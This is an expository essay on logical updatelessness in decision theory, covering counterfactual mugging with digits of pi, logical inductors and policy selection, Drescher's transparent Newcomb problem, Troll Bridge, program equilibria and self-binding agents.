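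Nesov thought the two cases differed in difficulty. Knowledge of the 10,000th digit enters the agent's reasoning in one place, which the predictor can find and change. Knowledge of whether 1 is even affects much more of that reasoning, so the edit would be harder and its result less intuitive, but Nesov saw no point at which the idea stopped making sense. The commenter replied that for either fact there is "no objective answer" to what the agent would have done, since the result depends on the predictor's code. If the reward were large enough, the agent would change its own code to suit the predictor. The commenter concluded that no decision algorithm could be reflectively stable for every problem of this kind.

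In the 2012 thread, another commenter pointed out that even a causal agent wouldn't have committed itself in advance to pay if 1 = 1, because it would already have known that 1 = 1. On this view, the prior should include only what the agent's creator knew when writing it. That fits Slepnev's argument about the weak programmer, but it makes the agent's later choices depend on when the creator happened to calculate the digit. If the creator had calculated it the day before writing the prior, the agent would refuse to pay.

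The agent must also consider how the predictor picked the digit. If the predictor looked for an even digit in order to collect $100, paying always loses. Nesov's version rules this out because the predictor would have run the game whatever the digit was. Suppose instead that the agent assigns probability s to a predictor that picks only even digits. The expected value of paying is then (1 − s) × $4,950 − s × $100, which is positive unless s is above 98%.

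Demski (2017), in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, built a theory around sequences of such cases. His agent follows whichever strategy has had the highest average payoff over a series of problems. Always paying earns $4,950 on average if the series is consecutive digits of pi, half of them even, but loses $100 each time if the series contains only the even digits. The agent may face the same request in both series, so its choice depends on which series it uses to represent the problem. Demski noted that the series plays a role similar to a prior, and suggested choosing the broader one unless there is a reason not to. The agent must still decide how broad the series should be, but it can sometimes do this by looking at how the predictor selects its cases.

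The 2018 post on universal inductors offers a more exact rule. Suppose the predictor offers $2 if a certain bit is 1, provided that the agent would pay $1 if it is 0. The agent can first look at a second bit, which matches the first 75% of the time. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Always paying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. If the agent looks and agrees to pay only when the second bit is 1, it expects

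0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625.

Looking before choosing a policy is better if the predictor keeps the second bit the same when it imagines a different first bit. If the predictor changes both, the agent should choose its policy before looking. The agent should therefore learn everything the predictor will hold fixed, then choose a policy for the rest. An agent that refused to learn any mathematics before choosing would lose money whenever the predictor left most of mathematics unchanged.

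This rule explains why an agent should usually not be updateless about whether 0 is even. A predictor that imagines a different 10,000th digit normally still imagines 0 as even, so the agent gains nothing by pretending not to know that it is. The first participant in the 2025 exchange reached a similar view. If the predictor looks up a digit and announces it, the agent should use everything it knew up to the announcement, because the real and imagined cases differ only from then on. If the predictor rewrote the agent's memory so that it remembered pi as always having started with 3.15, the agent would have to stop learning much earlier.

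## Choosing a policy at an early stage of reasoning

An agent that chooses its policy before it learns a harmful fact needs some beliefs on which to base the choice. Slepnev's logical prior would have come from the agent's creators. Abram Demski's method, policy selection, uses the agent's own beliefs from an early stage of its reasoning. The agent thinks for a short time, decides how it will use whatever it learns later, and then thinks for as long as it can. Demski sketched the idea in *Predictable Exploration* and developed it in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. In both posts, a logical inductor supplies the agent's beliefs.

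### Prices for mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices on a stock market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half. The prices on day n form a list, Pₙ. A slow deductive process publishes theorems, for example all those with proofs of up to n characters by day n. The traders are programs that read the price history and place orders, within a time limit that grows as a fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy a share every day and make 50 cents on each share after the theorem appeared. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit.

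Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an ordinary program can compute prices like these. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one fund, and each day it looks for prices at which the fund gains almost nothing. The prices must therefore come to reflect any pattern that a fast trader could profit from. If a simple program generates an endless series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the proofs are too long for anyone to have found by then. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests using such a price as an agent's confidence that an unfamiliar program will cooperate, before there is a proof either way.

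A logical inductor supplies beliefs, and a designer has to add a rule for acting on them. The obvious rule is to run the inductor as long as possible and then take the action with the highest expected payoff. In Drescher's problem, an agent with this rule learns the forecast and takes both boxes. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a similar defect. An agent may foresee that it will take the larger of two prizes whatever it learns, but want to commit in advance to taking the smaller one.

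### The two stages

Policy selection changes the rule. If the agent has time to run its inductor to day n, it proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the inductor to an earlier day f(n), where f(n) is much smaller than n. The logarithm of n is one possible choice.
2. It considers a list of policies. Each policy is a program that takes the later prices Pₙ as input and returns an action.
3. Using the prices on day f(n), it estimates its payoff given that it adopts each policy, and adopts the policy with the highest estimate.
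4. It runs the inductor to day n, gives the prices to the chosen policy and takes the action that the policy returns.

One policy on the list is "take whichever action looks best on day n". In most problems the agent should adopt it, and has reason to do so at the early stage. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor's current price for a statement approaches the price it expects to have later. They also show, roughly, that an inductor's current probability for a statement, conditional on its later probability being above p, is at least p. An agent that has to factorise a large number can therefore leave the work to the later stage, which an agent using a short proof search seemed unable to do.

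The early stage must be able to reason about a much longer computation. A sentence listing all the prices in Pₙ would be far too long to have a price yet, but the early stage can refer to Pₙ by a short description, because n is short when written in digits. If f(n) is the base-10 logarithm and n is 10^1000, the early stage ends on day 1,000, and n has only 1,001 digits. Demski assumes that the traders' running times grow exponentially, which is enough to give the early stage good beliefs about sentences of roughly this length once n is large.

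The agent also has to explore by occasionally adopting a policy at random. Otherwise, it might believe that taking a $10 prize would cost it $10, never take the prize, and never find out that it was wrong. The list of policies may grow with n, but only slowly. If the agent has poor estimates for thousands of policies, it has probably overrated the one with the highest estimate. When the list grows slowly, a trader can make money by betting against all the policies near the top, which lowers their prices.

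### Drescher's problem with an inductor on each side

In Demski's version of Drescher's problem, the agent and the predictor use the same inductor. The agent can run it to day n, but the predictor can run it only to some day m between f(n) and n. The predictor fills the large box according to the inductor's price on day m for the statement that the agent one-boxes.

On day f(n), the agent doesn't know the forecast. It expects the forecast to fit whatever policy it adopts, so it values "one-box whatever the later prices are" at about $1,000,000 and "take whichever action looks best on day n" at about $1,000. It adopts the first. The predictor has enough time to repeat the early stage, so it sees which policy the agent adopted and fills the box. By day n the agent knows that the box is full and that two-boxing would pay $1,000 more, but its policy doesn't use this information.

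The exact policy depends on the predictor's rule. Suppose the predictor fills the box if it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%. An agent that one-boxes with probability 0.96 always finds the box full, and takes the extra $1,000 in 4% of cases. Its expected payoff is

$1,000,000 + 0.04 × $1,000 = $1,000,040.

Demski also considers a predictor that puts money in the box in proportion to its confidence, for example $960,000 at a probability of 0.96.

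| Probability of one-boxing | Payoff with a 95% cutoff | Payoff with a proportional amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.96 | $1,000,040 | $960,040 |
| 0.95 | $1,000,050 | $950,050 |
| 0.94 | $60 | $940,060 |
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

With the cutoff, the agent does best by one-boxing with a probability just above 95%. With the proportional rule, each percentage point of probability it gives to two-boxing takes $10,000 out of the box and gains the agent only $10, so it should always one-box.

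The agent needs a source of randomness that the predictor can't work out, and a self-referring sentence can provide one. Consider the sentence "on day m, the price of this sentence is below 96 cents". Traders would buy it if the price were clearly lower, since it would then be true, and sell it if the price were clearly higher, since it would then be false. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of such sentences approaches 96 cents, so closely that no fast trader can tell which side it will fall on. The agent can adopt the policy of one-boxing if the sentence is true. By day n it can check the price, but on day m the predictor can only give one-boxing a probability of about 0.96. A sentence about the price on day f(n) wouldn't work, because the predictor can run the inductor that far and look the price up. Using 0.96 is safer than 0.95 because prices only approach their target.

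The extra $40 hardly matters, but it shows that the method can fit a policy to a predictor's rule. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports a similarly structured experiment. A learning agent chooses a probability p of one-boxing, and a predictor with accuracy α reads this policy and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The agent had full information about the payoffs and consistently found the best policy, which was to two-box when α was below 0.55. This suggests that an agent can learn to choose well when a predictor reads its policy. The experiment doesn't test the harder part of Drescher's problem, in which the agent can work out the forecast before it acts.

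### Why an early inductor can rely on the predictor

A proof-based agent is very unlikely to find a short enough proof that the predictor makes no mistakes, but an inductor can become confident without one. Suppose the inductor's deductive process uses only Peano arithmetic, while the predictor uses the stronger theory ZFC. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if ZFC is consistent, the inductor eventually assigns probability near 1 to the claim that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction shorter than a given length. That length can grow as fast as any computable function of n.

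A program that assumed every theory to be consistent until someone found a contradiction would pass this test too. But an inductor also learns to reject inconsistent theories. If a simple program generates a series of them, the inductor learns to give the nth theory a low probability of being consistent by day n, however long its shortest contradiction is. The inductor's confidence in ZFC therefore carries some information.

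The inductor can learn from examples whether the predictor's forecasts are correct, which consistency alone doesn't guarantee. Demski's agent faces a series of problems, one for each n, and cares only about its payoff in the current one. The smaller problems serve as the examples, and nobody has to play them because the agent can calculate what happens in each. Peano arithmetic can settle whether the forecast matched the choice, since that is a fact about finite computations. If the forecasts keep matching, a trader can profit by betting on the next match, and the inductor comes to give that match a high probability before it can run the predictor.

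This confidence makes the early stage useful in Drescher's problem. At that stage, the agent knows enough to link its policy to the forecast but can't yet compute the forecast. Demski argues that an agent recovers something close to a designer's view of the problem by going back to an early stage of its reasoning. Each stage gives a slightly different version of the problem, and Demski doesn't think any of them is the correct one.

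### When the early stage should end

Suppose the agent can run its inductor to day 10^12, the predictor can run it to day 1,000, and the prices relevant to the boxes become sensible on about day 50.

| Choice of f(n) | Early stage ends | Result |
|---|---|---|
| log₁₀ n | Day 12 | The agent chooses its policy by unreliable prices |
| n^(1/6) | Day 100 | The agent adopts one-boxing, and the predictor sees this |
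| n^(1/2) | Day 1,000,000 | The agent already knows the forecast, and two-boxes |

Only the middle choice is good, and the designer would need to know about both day 50 and day 1,000 to make it. Demski's results avoid this difficulty by letting n grow without limit. If the predictor's day m also grows, and faster than log n, then day log n is eventually both late enough and early enough. But n may have to be very large. With a base-10 logarithm, the early stage doesn't reach day 50 until n is 10^50.

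A designer can't work out from the theory of logical inductors when the prices become sensible, because the definition constrains only long-run behaviour and guarantees nothing about any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that someone could ruin an inductor's beliefs on day 23, for example by setting every price to zero, and the result would still satisfy the definition. They also prove that no program can calculate, for every provable statement, a day after which the statement's price will stay close to $1. A designer may learn from experience that some choice of f usually works, but can't derive a safe one from the definition.

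The same choice affects other problems. In the mugging with a digit of pi, the agent pays only if the digit is too hard to compute at the early stage. Making it pay for easier digits requires a slower-growing f, and therefore cruder beliefs about everything else. In another of Demski's cases, a creator examines an agent's code and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never having existed. If it is still uncertain at the early stage whether it exists, it adopts the policy of planting. But if the inductor starts with axioms about the agent, or with the agent's observations, it may already have inferred that the agent exists by the time the agent chooses a policy, and planting then looks like a pure loss.

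Demski acknowledged this weakness and called policy selection "just a dirty trick". Paul Christiano asked how it differed from UDT2, Wei Dai's proposal for an agent that also decides how long to think about its policy. Demski answered that policy selection has a precise definition, which UDT2 lacks, and that it is only mostly updateless, with f controlling how much. He didn't expect it to solve any problem that UDT2 would get wrong.

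### Adding more stages

Richard Ngo proposed nesting the stages. The agent would run the inductor to day f(f(n)) and use those prices to decide how to use the prices on day f(n), which it would then use to decide how to act on the prices on day n. If n is 10^1000 and f is the base-10 logarithm, the three stages end on day 3, day 1,000 and day 10^1000.

Demski replied that it would be better to find a way to follow human intuitions about which facts an agent should be updateless about, since mistakes in either direction are serious. An agent that is too updateless may give up control to beings that nobody thinks exist, while one that updates too readily may miss chances to cooperate.

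Martín Soto agreed that nesting can help in particular cases, and had used some of it in work with Demski. But Soto argued that it does not remove the trade-off. Each extra stage gives the agent another chance to choose before it learns something harmful, but also makes the result depend more on a very early stage, when the agent may choose badly. In the example, everything starts from the prices on day 3. Soto thought the general problem unsolvable, because the chaos of an early stage is just a lack of information, and the harmful knowledge of a late stage is information too. A designer could avoid both only by already knowing which information the agent should use, or by being lucky with the prior.

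Soto is right that no fixed schedule can suit every problem. Whatever f is, the predictor in one problem may stop before day f(n), and the rules of another may take longer than f(n) days to understand. Nesting would be more useful if the agent could tell at the first stage how unreliable its judgment was, because it could then adopt the policy of leaving the choice to the next stage. Demski makes this point in a 2019 follow-up, *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*. But an inductor's early prices aren't guaranteed to reflect their own unreliability, so on day 3 the agent may be confident in a bad policy.

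Stuart Armstrong suggested that the agent look for muggings and cases like Drescher's at the beginning, and commit as soon as it finds one. Demski thought the agent would be too poor at recognising them at that stage. He allowed that ignoring a fact may be right in a special case, but he didn't think all information divides neatly into facts to use and facts to ignore. An agent can ask more generally how its action should depend on each fact, and refusing to use the forecast is one possible answer.

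Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, are more critical of early prices. They write that the judgements of an inductor's initial state will be "basically arbitrary", and that the version of UDT which Soto and Demski had built on logical induction was "not a very good one". They would prefer an agent that needs no fixed cut-off and that acts as if it had updated on a fact unless it has a reason not to. Their starting point is the usual way of splitting an expected payoff over the possible observations o:

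E(payoff | policy) = Σ P(o | policy) · E(payoff | policy, o)

An agent can treat an observation as settled and choose the best response to it if that response affects neither the probabilities of the observations nor the payoffs under the other observations. This is the case for an agent that has factorised a number. In Drescher's problem, the response to "the forecast is one-box" affects the probability of that forecast, so the agent has to consider the whole policy.

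Applying this to an inductor is difficult because the agent's observation is then its entire list of prices, and a sentence describing that list is longer than any sentence that has a price. Demski and colleagues describe an unpublished modification by Sam Eisenstat that extends the prices to longer sentences. They conjecture, but have not proved, that this modification and a few further conditions would give a satisfactory theory.

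### Troll Bridge

A better choice of f doesn't seem to help with Troll Bridge, a problem that Demski credits mainly to Eisenstat. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying where it is. A troll blows up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses for a bad reason. Demski counts crossing merely in order to explore as a bad reason. The agent should plainly cross on purpose, but *Troll Bridge* gives an argument that persuades it not to:

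1. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing pays −10, and that it crosses anyway.
2. Staying pays 0, so the agent wouldn't cross on purpose. It must be exploring, unless its logic is inconsistent.
3. The troll blows up the bridge in either case, so crossing does pay −10.
4. Therefore, if "crossing pays −10" has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it has a proof.

An agent with an inductor may cross safely for a long time before it finds this argument, and then stop. After that it crosses only when it explores, and the bridge blows up each time, which seems to confirm the proof. In a version for an agent with ordinary probabilities, the loss from the explosion could be as small as 0.000001 and the agent would still refuse to cross, because it is certain that the bridge would blow up.

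The agent would earn more if it never derived the proof, just as it would if it never derived the forecast in Drescher's problem. But computing a forecast takes the predictor's whole running time, which grows with n, so the early stage can't compute it if f grows slowly enough. The troll argument is a single general proof, so any f that keeps growing will eventually give the early stage enough time to find it. An f that stops growing would leave the agent with crude beliefs forever.

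Christiano didn't believe the argument and suggested checking what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial wealth made trades that favored crossing. Demski expected that trader to lose its money as soon as the proof appeared, at least if the price of a proved statement jumps straight to $1, but agreed that this needed checking. In 2017 Demski had not checked the proof sketch for policy selection in detail, and the later post leaves out the proof for inductors. The failure is therefore likely, but less firmly established than the failures of proof-based agents.

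### When the other party also chooses early

Drescher's predictor follows a fixed rule, so the agent gains by settling its policy where the predictor can see it. Another agent using policy selection would try to do the same. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski describes the result as a race in which each agent tries to commit before the other, and so commits with less and less information. Choosing a whole policy is also harder than choosing an action, and the race leaves less time for it. In the number-writing game, two such agents might each adopt the policy of writing 9 whatever they learn about the other. Their numbers would then add up to 18, and both would get nothing.

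Demski suspects that agents need to learn about each other to avoid such outcomes, which means updating on at least some of what they calculate. A comment under *Who's afraid of acausal trades* (2026), a post about trade between parties that can't communicate, makes a similar criticism. According to the comment, updateless policy selection is the best way to exploit existing coordination, for example between one agent's earlier and later selves, but it doesn't help establish coordination between agents that had not previously thought about each other.

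The commenter proposes a contract, which is a computation that each party allows to influence its policy. In the number-writing game, a contract could require both players to write 5. Each party would choose a contract by its own values, but usually without knowing the consequences of following it. The commenter accepts that starting to let such a computation influence policy is itself a logical update, and that it probably breaks some of the properties updateless agents are meant to have. An agent that adopts a contract must let the result of a later computation change its actions, while still preventing the forecast in Drescher's problem from changing them.

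## Handing the choice to a weaker successor

An agent that has trouble keeping a harmful result from influencing its choice could give up the ability to compute that result. It could build a successor too slow to run the predictor and let the successor choose, or it could cut down its own program until it is equally slow. In Drescher's story, the weaker agent leaves with $1,000,000, and the stronger agent has everything it needs to build a similar agent.

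The successor must one-box when it doesn't know the forecast, which rules out a slowed-down causal agent, since that would take both boxes. The predictor must also be able to understand how the successor works. A slow UDT program can meet both conditions. Unlike a program that always one-boxes, it can also read the rules and take both boxes when it faces Nesov's rock.

### Before or after the prediction

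How much a handover earns depends on whether the predictor takes it into account. If the predictor doesn't, it will leave the large box empty, as it would for the strong agent, and the successor will one-box, wrongly believing that the predictor understands it.

| | Predictor expects the weak successor to choose | Predictor expects the strong agent to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hands over before the prediction | $1,000,000 | $0 |
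| Agent hands over after the prediction | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent keeps the choice and two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor has yet to act and will read whatever program is then in place, the agent can bring about the left column by handing over the choice. It then gains $999,000 compared with staying strong. If the predictor notices the handover only with probability v, handing over is worth v × $1,000,000 on average, which is more than the $1,000 from staying strong whenever v is above 0.1%.

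If the predictor has already acted, it can only have studied the original program and forecast whether that program would hand over the choice. The last two rows of the table are then Newcomb's problem, with handing over in place of one-boxing. The strong agent can simulate the predictor and learn which column it is in. In either column it gets $1,000 more by keeping the choice, so it doesn't hand over. The predictor can work this out without running the agent, so it leaves the box empty. A second weak program to decide about the handover wouldn't help, because the agent would first have to decide whether to build it.

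Soares and Fallenstein describe a causal agent whose payoff depends on when it rewrites itself. The agent is about to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the copying, the agent rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, because the copy will inherit the change. If it hasn't done so by the time it is copied, each copy regards the other's decision as independent of its own, refuses to rewrite itself, and gets 1.

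In another of their cases, rewriting helps only if the other party foresees it. A researcher has stolen the original code of a wealthy trading program and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the program pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident of being paid. After the theft but before the release, the program can rewrite itself to refuse. A causal agent sees no benefit in this, because the researcher is studying the old code. If the researcher releases the virus anyway, refusing costs the program $50 million more than paying, so the agent might pay up to $49 million to avoid the change. An agent that expects the researcher's forecast to match its own decision makes the change, and the researcher foresees this and never releases the virus.

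That reasoning requires the agent not to know the forecast when it decides. In Drescher's problem, the strong agent can find out the forecast first, so it has to hand over the choice before it simulates the predictor, or else ignore what the simulation showed. Handing over therefore takes the same restraint it was meant to replace, but only until the handover instead of until the final choice. After that, a lapse is impossible as long as the successor can't restore the lost power, and the predictor has less to check.

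### Why the weaker player gets nine dollars

In Slepnev's number-writing game, the simpler player demands $9 of the $10 and the stronger one settles for $1. The simpler player benefits because it can't look at the other's number and adjust its own. It also needs the stronger player to foresee its demand for $9, which would otherwise be worthless.

Suppose each player chooses in advance whether to send a weak program, which writes 9 without examining its opponent, or a strong one, which simulates its opponent and makes the best reply. Slepnev presumed that two superintelligences would agree on $5 each. The table gives one player's winnings.

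| | Other player sends weak program | Other player sends strong program |
|---|---|---|
| Sends weak program | $0 | $9 |
| Sends strong program | $1 | $5 |

This is the game of Chicken, in which each driver hopes the other will swerve. If one player visibly sends a weak program first, the other does best to send a strong one and accept $1. If neither can see what the other is sending, in one equilibrium each sends the weak program 80% of the time. Both get nothing in 64% of games, and each averages $1.80, far below the $5 each would get if neither could send a weak program.

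In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, the economists Gilboa and Samet found a similar advantage in repeated games between an unlimited player and one restricted to a class of finite automata, which are simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. The unlimited player has a strategy that is best whatever the machine does, and in some games the weaker player can exploit this to "blackmail" it. But in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the unlimited player can limit the machine's long-run payoff to the most the machine could guarantee itself against any opponent. The weaker player can therefore gain a concession only when the stronger player also has something to lose.

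Drescher's predictor gives up nothing by filling the box, because its only goal is to predict correctly. A slow agent and a slow predictor can both achieve their goals, so they avoid the conflict that ruins the outcome for two weak players in the number-writing game.

### Programs that read each other

The players in the number-writing game could avoid the collision if each could make its demand depend on the other's program. In a program game, each player submits a program, which receives the code of the other programs and then chooses that player's action. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, use Moshe Tennenholtz's term "program equilibrium" for a set of programs in which no player gains by submitting a different one. A program game resembles a handover before the prediction, because each player chooses its program before anyone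 reads it.

Each player can submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, write 5; otherwise write 10". Two copies get $5 each, and a player who submits anything else against it gets nothing. Neither player gains by sending a weak program that demands $9, and neither has to give up computing power. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this type can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by choosing independently, as long as each gets at least what it could secure if the others did their worst. That minimum is $0 in this game, so a similar pair of programs could enforce a split of $9 and $1. The theorem does not determine which split the players will settle on.

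The identity test fails if one player types an extra space, because both programs then write 10 and both players get nothing. Critch analyses a sturdier program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which searches for a proof, up to some length, that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. When two such programs play each other, each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first. Both programs cooperate if their length limits are large enough, even if the limits differ. The program with the longer search is no worse off for it, because it cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent will, whereas Drescher's agent would make the most profitable reply.

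Proofs about a large, opaque program may be impossible to find, but one can still run it. Two programs that each simulate the other and copy the result would never finish. Caspar Oesterheld's solution, in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), is to add a small chance ε of stopping:

```
with probability ε: cooperate
otherwise: run the opponent's program against this one and copy its action
```

When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates without doing so. The program that ran it copies that move, as does each program further up the chain, so both players cooperate. The chain contains (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, or 19 if ε is 0.05.

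Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. An opponent that always defects against this program averages 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε, which is 1.10 when ε is 0.05, compared with 2 for cooperating. Reducing ε to 0.01 lowers the defector's average to 1.02 but lengthens the average chain to 99 simulations.

The simulating program also cooperates with some opponents of a different design. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) considers it alongside several proof-based programs, including one that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Oesterheld explained to Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* that this proof is easy to find when the opponent is the simulating program, which either cooperates anyway or copies its opponent's simulated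 action.

With three players, each simulation would start up to two more, and for small ε the number of simulations can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by letting the programs share a source of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. The simulating program also cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Oesterheld was unsure how serious this is, since an opponent that seems to always cooperate may be part of a strategy that punishes anyone who exploits it.

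The same design would suit an agent in Drescher's problem, without a weaker successor. With probability ε, the agent one-boxes without looking. Otherwise, it simulates the predictor and follows the forecast. A forecast of "one-box" is then always correct, while a forecast of "two-box" fails with probability ε. A predictor that can detect this and is designed to be accurate therefore fills the box. But the agent must leave $1,000 behind when it knows that the box is full. This is no problem in a program game, because nobody can change a program after submitting it.

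### A weak agent in control of a strong one

A weak successor is easy to predict, but it is bad at other tasks that require computing power. An agent that also expects such tasks, such as factorising a large number for a prize, would rather have a strong successor that still chooses as the weak agent would have wanted. Scott Garrabrant discussed this arrangement in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017). Garrabrant uses "robust delegation" to mean the problem of a limited agent directing a more powerful one. The limited agent starts out in control because it designs the other, and the hard part is keeping control.

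An agent that is updateless only about observations doesn't face this problem. In the usual models, it knows all of logic from the start and learns only from what it sees, so it never becomes more capable. It can therefore write down a response to every possible observation at the start, and its later selves only have to look up the right entry. In counterfactual mugging, the relevant entry is "if asked for the $100, pay it".

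A logically updateless agent learns mathematics as it goes, so its later selves reason better than the early one that has to make the plan. A plan written as a table covering every combination of answers to 300 yes-or-no questions would need 2^300 entries, or about 2 × 10^90. The early agent also can't write the entry "if someone offers a prize for factorising N, answer with these factors", because it doesn't know the factors. It has to write a program that will find them, and a program good enough to do so may also be able to run the predictor. Garrabrant thinks logical updatelessness is the harder kind, because the early agent must hand the choice to something stronger than itself whose workings it can't follow.

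The early agent might approve a successor only after proving that the successor's choices will be good. Filan uses Löb's theorem to explain the problem with this. An agent generally can't prove that everything its own proof system proves is true, so it can't give blanket approval to a successor that uses the same system. If it instead checks in advance everything the successor might prove, it could probably have proved those things itself, so it has little reason to build the successor.

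According to Garrabrant, a reflectively stable agent needs a single centre of control that is simple enough for its earliest stage to understand and that its latest stage still obeys. Policy selection fits this description. In Drescher's problem, its early stage completely understands the policy it adopts, which is to one-box regardless of the later prices. In most other problems, the early stage leaves the choice to its stronger later self, which it then has to trust.

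### Which program counts as the agent

When an agent hands over to a successor with different code, it may be unclear which of the two the predictor's forecast was about. UDT identifies an agent by its code, and the agent treats the output of every program with that code as its own choice. *Identity and quining in UDT* presents the anti-Newcomb problem, in which a UDT agent would want to rewrite itself for this reason. The predictor fills the boxes by the usual rule, but it simulates what a UDT agent would do in the player's place, whoever the player is.

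A UDT player can't tell this problem apart from the ordinary one. It one-boxes, so the simulated UDT agent does too, and the player gets $1,000,000. A causal player takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000, because the simulated agent still uses UDT and one-boxes. A UDT agent that could replace itself with a two-boxer beforehand would therefore gain $1,000. The usual test of fairness doesn't exclude the problem, since any two players who make the same choice get the same amount.

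The post proposes that an agent should identify itself by its origin. Call the program or programmer that built the agent its precursor. The two definitions lead the agent to evaluate a policy π differently:

By code: E(payoff | this program follows π)

By origin: E(payoff | the precursor built a program that follows π)

Under the definition by origin, the agent considers what would have happened if its precursor had built something else. In the anti-Newcomb problem, the predictor would still have simulated a UDT agent, so the agent takes both boxes. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the predictor would have examined a different program, so the agent takes only one box.

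| Program the predictor simulates | Player defined by code (UDT) | Causal player | Player defined by origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| A UDT agent | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| An agent defined by origin | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A commenter objected to the last row, pointing out that a player defined by origin could get $1,000,000 there by one-boxing, since the simulated agent would then one-box too. The post's author replied that a precursor can't change what the predictor simulates, so it has no reason to build a one-boxer. No other kind of player does better in that row than the one defined by origin, but only because that player's theory recommends two-boxing, which leaves the box empty for everyone. If its theory recommended one-boxing, it would get $999,000 more, but a causal player would beat it by $1,000. The commenter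 also argued that a predictor can be set against any decision algorithm in this way, so an algorithm can't be bad just because another agent beats it in some situation.

The case is stronger evidence against defining an agent by its code than for defining it by its origin. Defining it by code is too broad when a predictor simulates the agent's theory regardless of who is playing. The definition can also be too narrow, because an agent that has since rewritten itself no longer matches the program the predictor studied. A successor defined by its origin can still recognize its connection to the prediction, because the predictor would have forecast a different handover if the precursor had been going to build something else. Another commenter objected that agents defined by origin would fail to cooperate with their copies. The author replied that they would cooperate when their precursors are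 alike, since both precursors would build the same thing.

Wei Dai raised a problem closer to Drescher's. A successor with more computing power than its precursor can simulate the precursor and learn exactly what the precursor built. The successor would then have to evaluate most policies by supposing something it knows to be false. The author suggested that the successor estimate payoffs with only as much computation as the precursor had, and use its extra power to compare more policies. A strong successor would still have to reason about its own origin as if it were weak.

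## Whether a refusal to compute lasts

A successor too slow to run the predictor can't later decide to run it, but an agent that has kept its computing power can. Suppose such an agent has refused to work out the forecast, or settled on one-boxing early in its reasoning, and the predictor has now filled the large box. The agent could still simulate the predictor, take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000.

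A predictor that understands the agent would foresee this change of mind, though, and have left the box empty. Even a small chance of lapsing is expensive. If a program has ten opportunities to call the simulator before it chooses, and a 1% chance of doing so each time, it avoids calling the simulator altogether 90.4% of the time. A predictor that foresees every lapse fills the box only in those cases, so the program averages about $904,000. With a hundred opportunities, the average falls to about $367,000.

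An evidential agent that hasn't looked still has a reason not to, even after the predictor has acted, because looking would still be bad news about the contents. The agent loses this reason once it knows the forecast. An agent that chose its policy first and then ran the simulation is in the same position, because it knows that the box is full and that it can take $1,000 more.

### Resolute and sophisticated agents

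People face similar temptations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes someone who plans to save for retirement but prefers one more small indulgence whenever the time comes to save. A naive agent makes such a plan, expects to keep it, and breaks it. A resolute agent keeps the plan even though it would now prefer something else. A sophisticated agent foresees that it won't keep the plan and acts in advance to reduce the harm, often by removing the tempting option.

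Odysseus was a sophisticated chooser. He wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his crew, who had wax in their ears, tie him to the mast. The wax is like declining to compute the forecast, while the rope is like computing it after giving up the power to choose. A resolute Odysseus would have needed neither, because he would have kept to his course even after hearing the song.

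In *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024), a sophisticated agent has no way to bind itself. It treats its selves at different times as players in a game and works backwards from the last one. An evidential agent in Drescher's problem would reason like this:

1. When I choose, I will take both boxes if I know the forecast, and one box if I don't.
2. If I simulate the predictor, I will therefore take both boxes, and the large one is probably empty.
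3. If I don't simulate it, I will one-box, and the large box is probably full.
4. So I shouldn't simulate it.

This agent doesn't need to bind itself in advance as long as simulating the predictor is the only way it could learn the forecast. If the large box is transparent, the agent can foresee that it will take both boxes, so it has to bind itself before the predictor makes its forecast.

| Agent | It learns the forecast only by simulating | It sees the contents anyway |
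|---|---|---|
| Naive | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Sophisticated, can't bind itself | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Sophisticated, binds itself before the prediction | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
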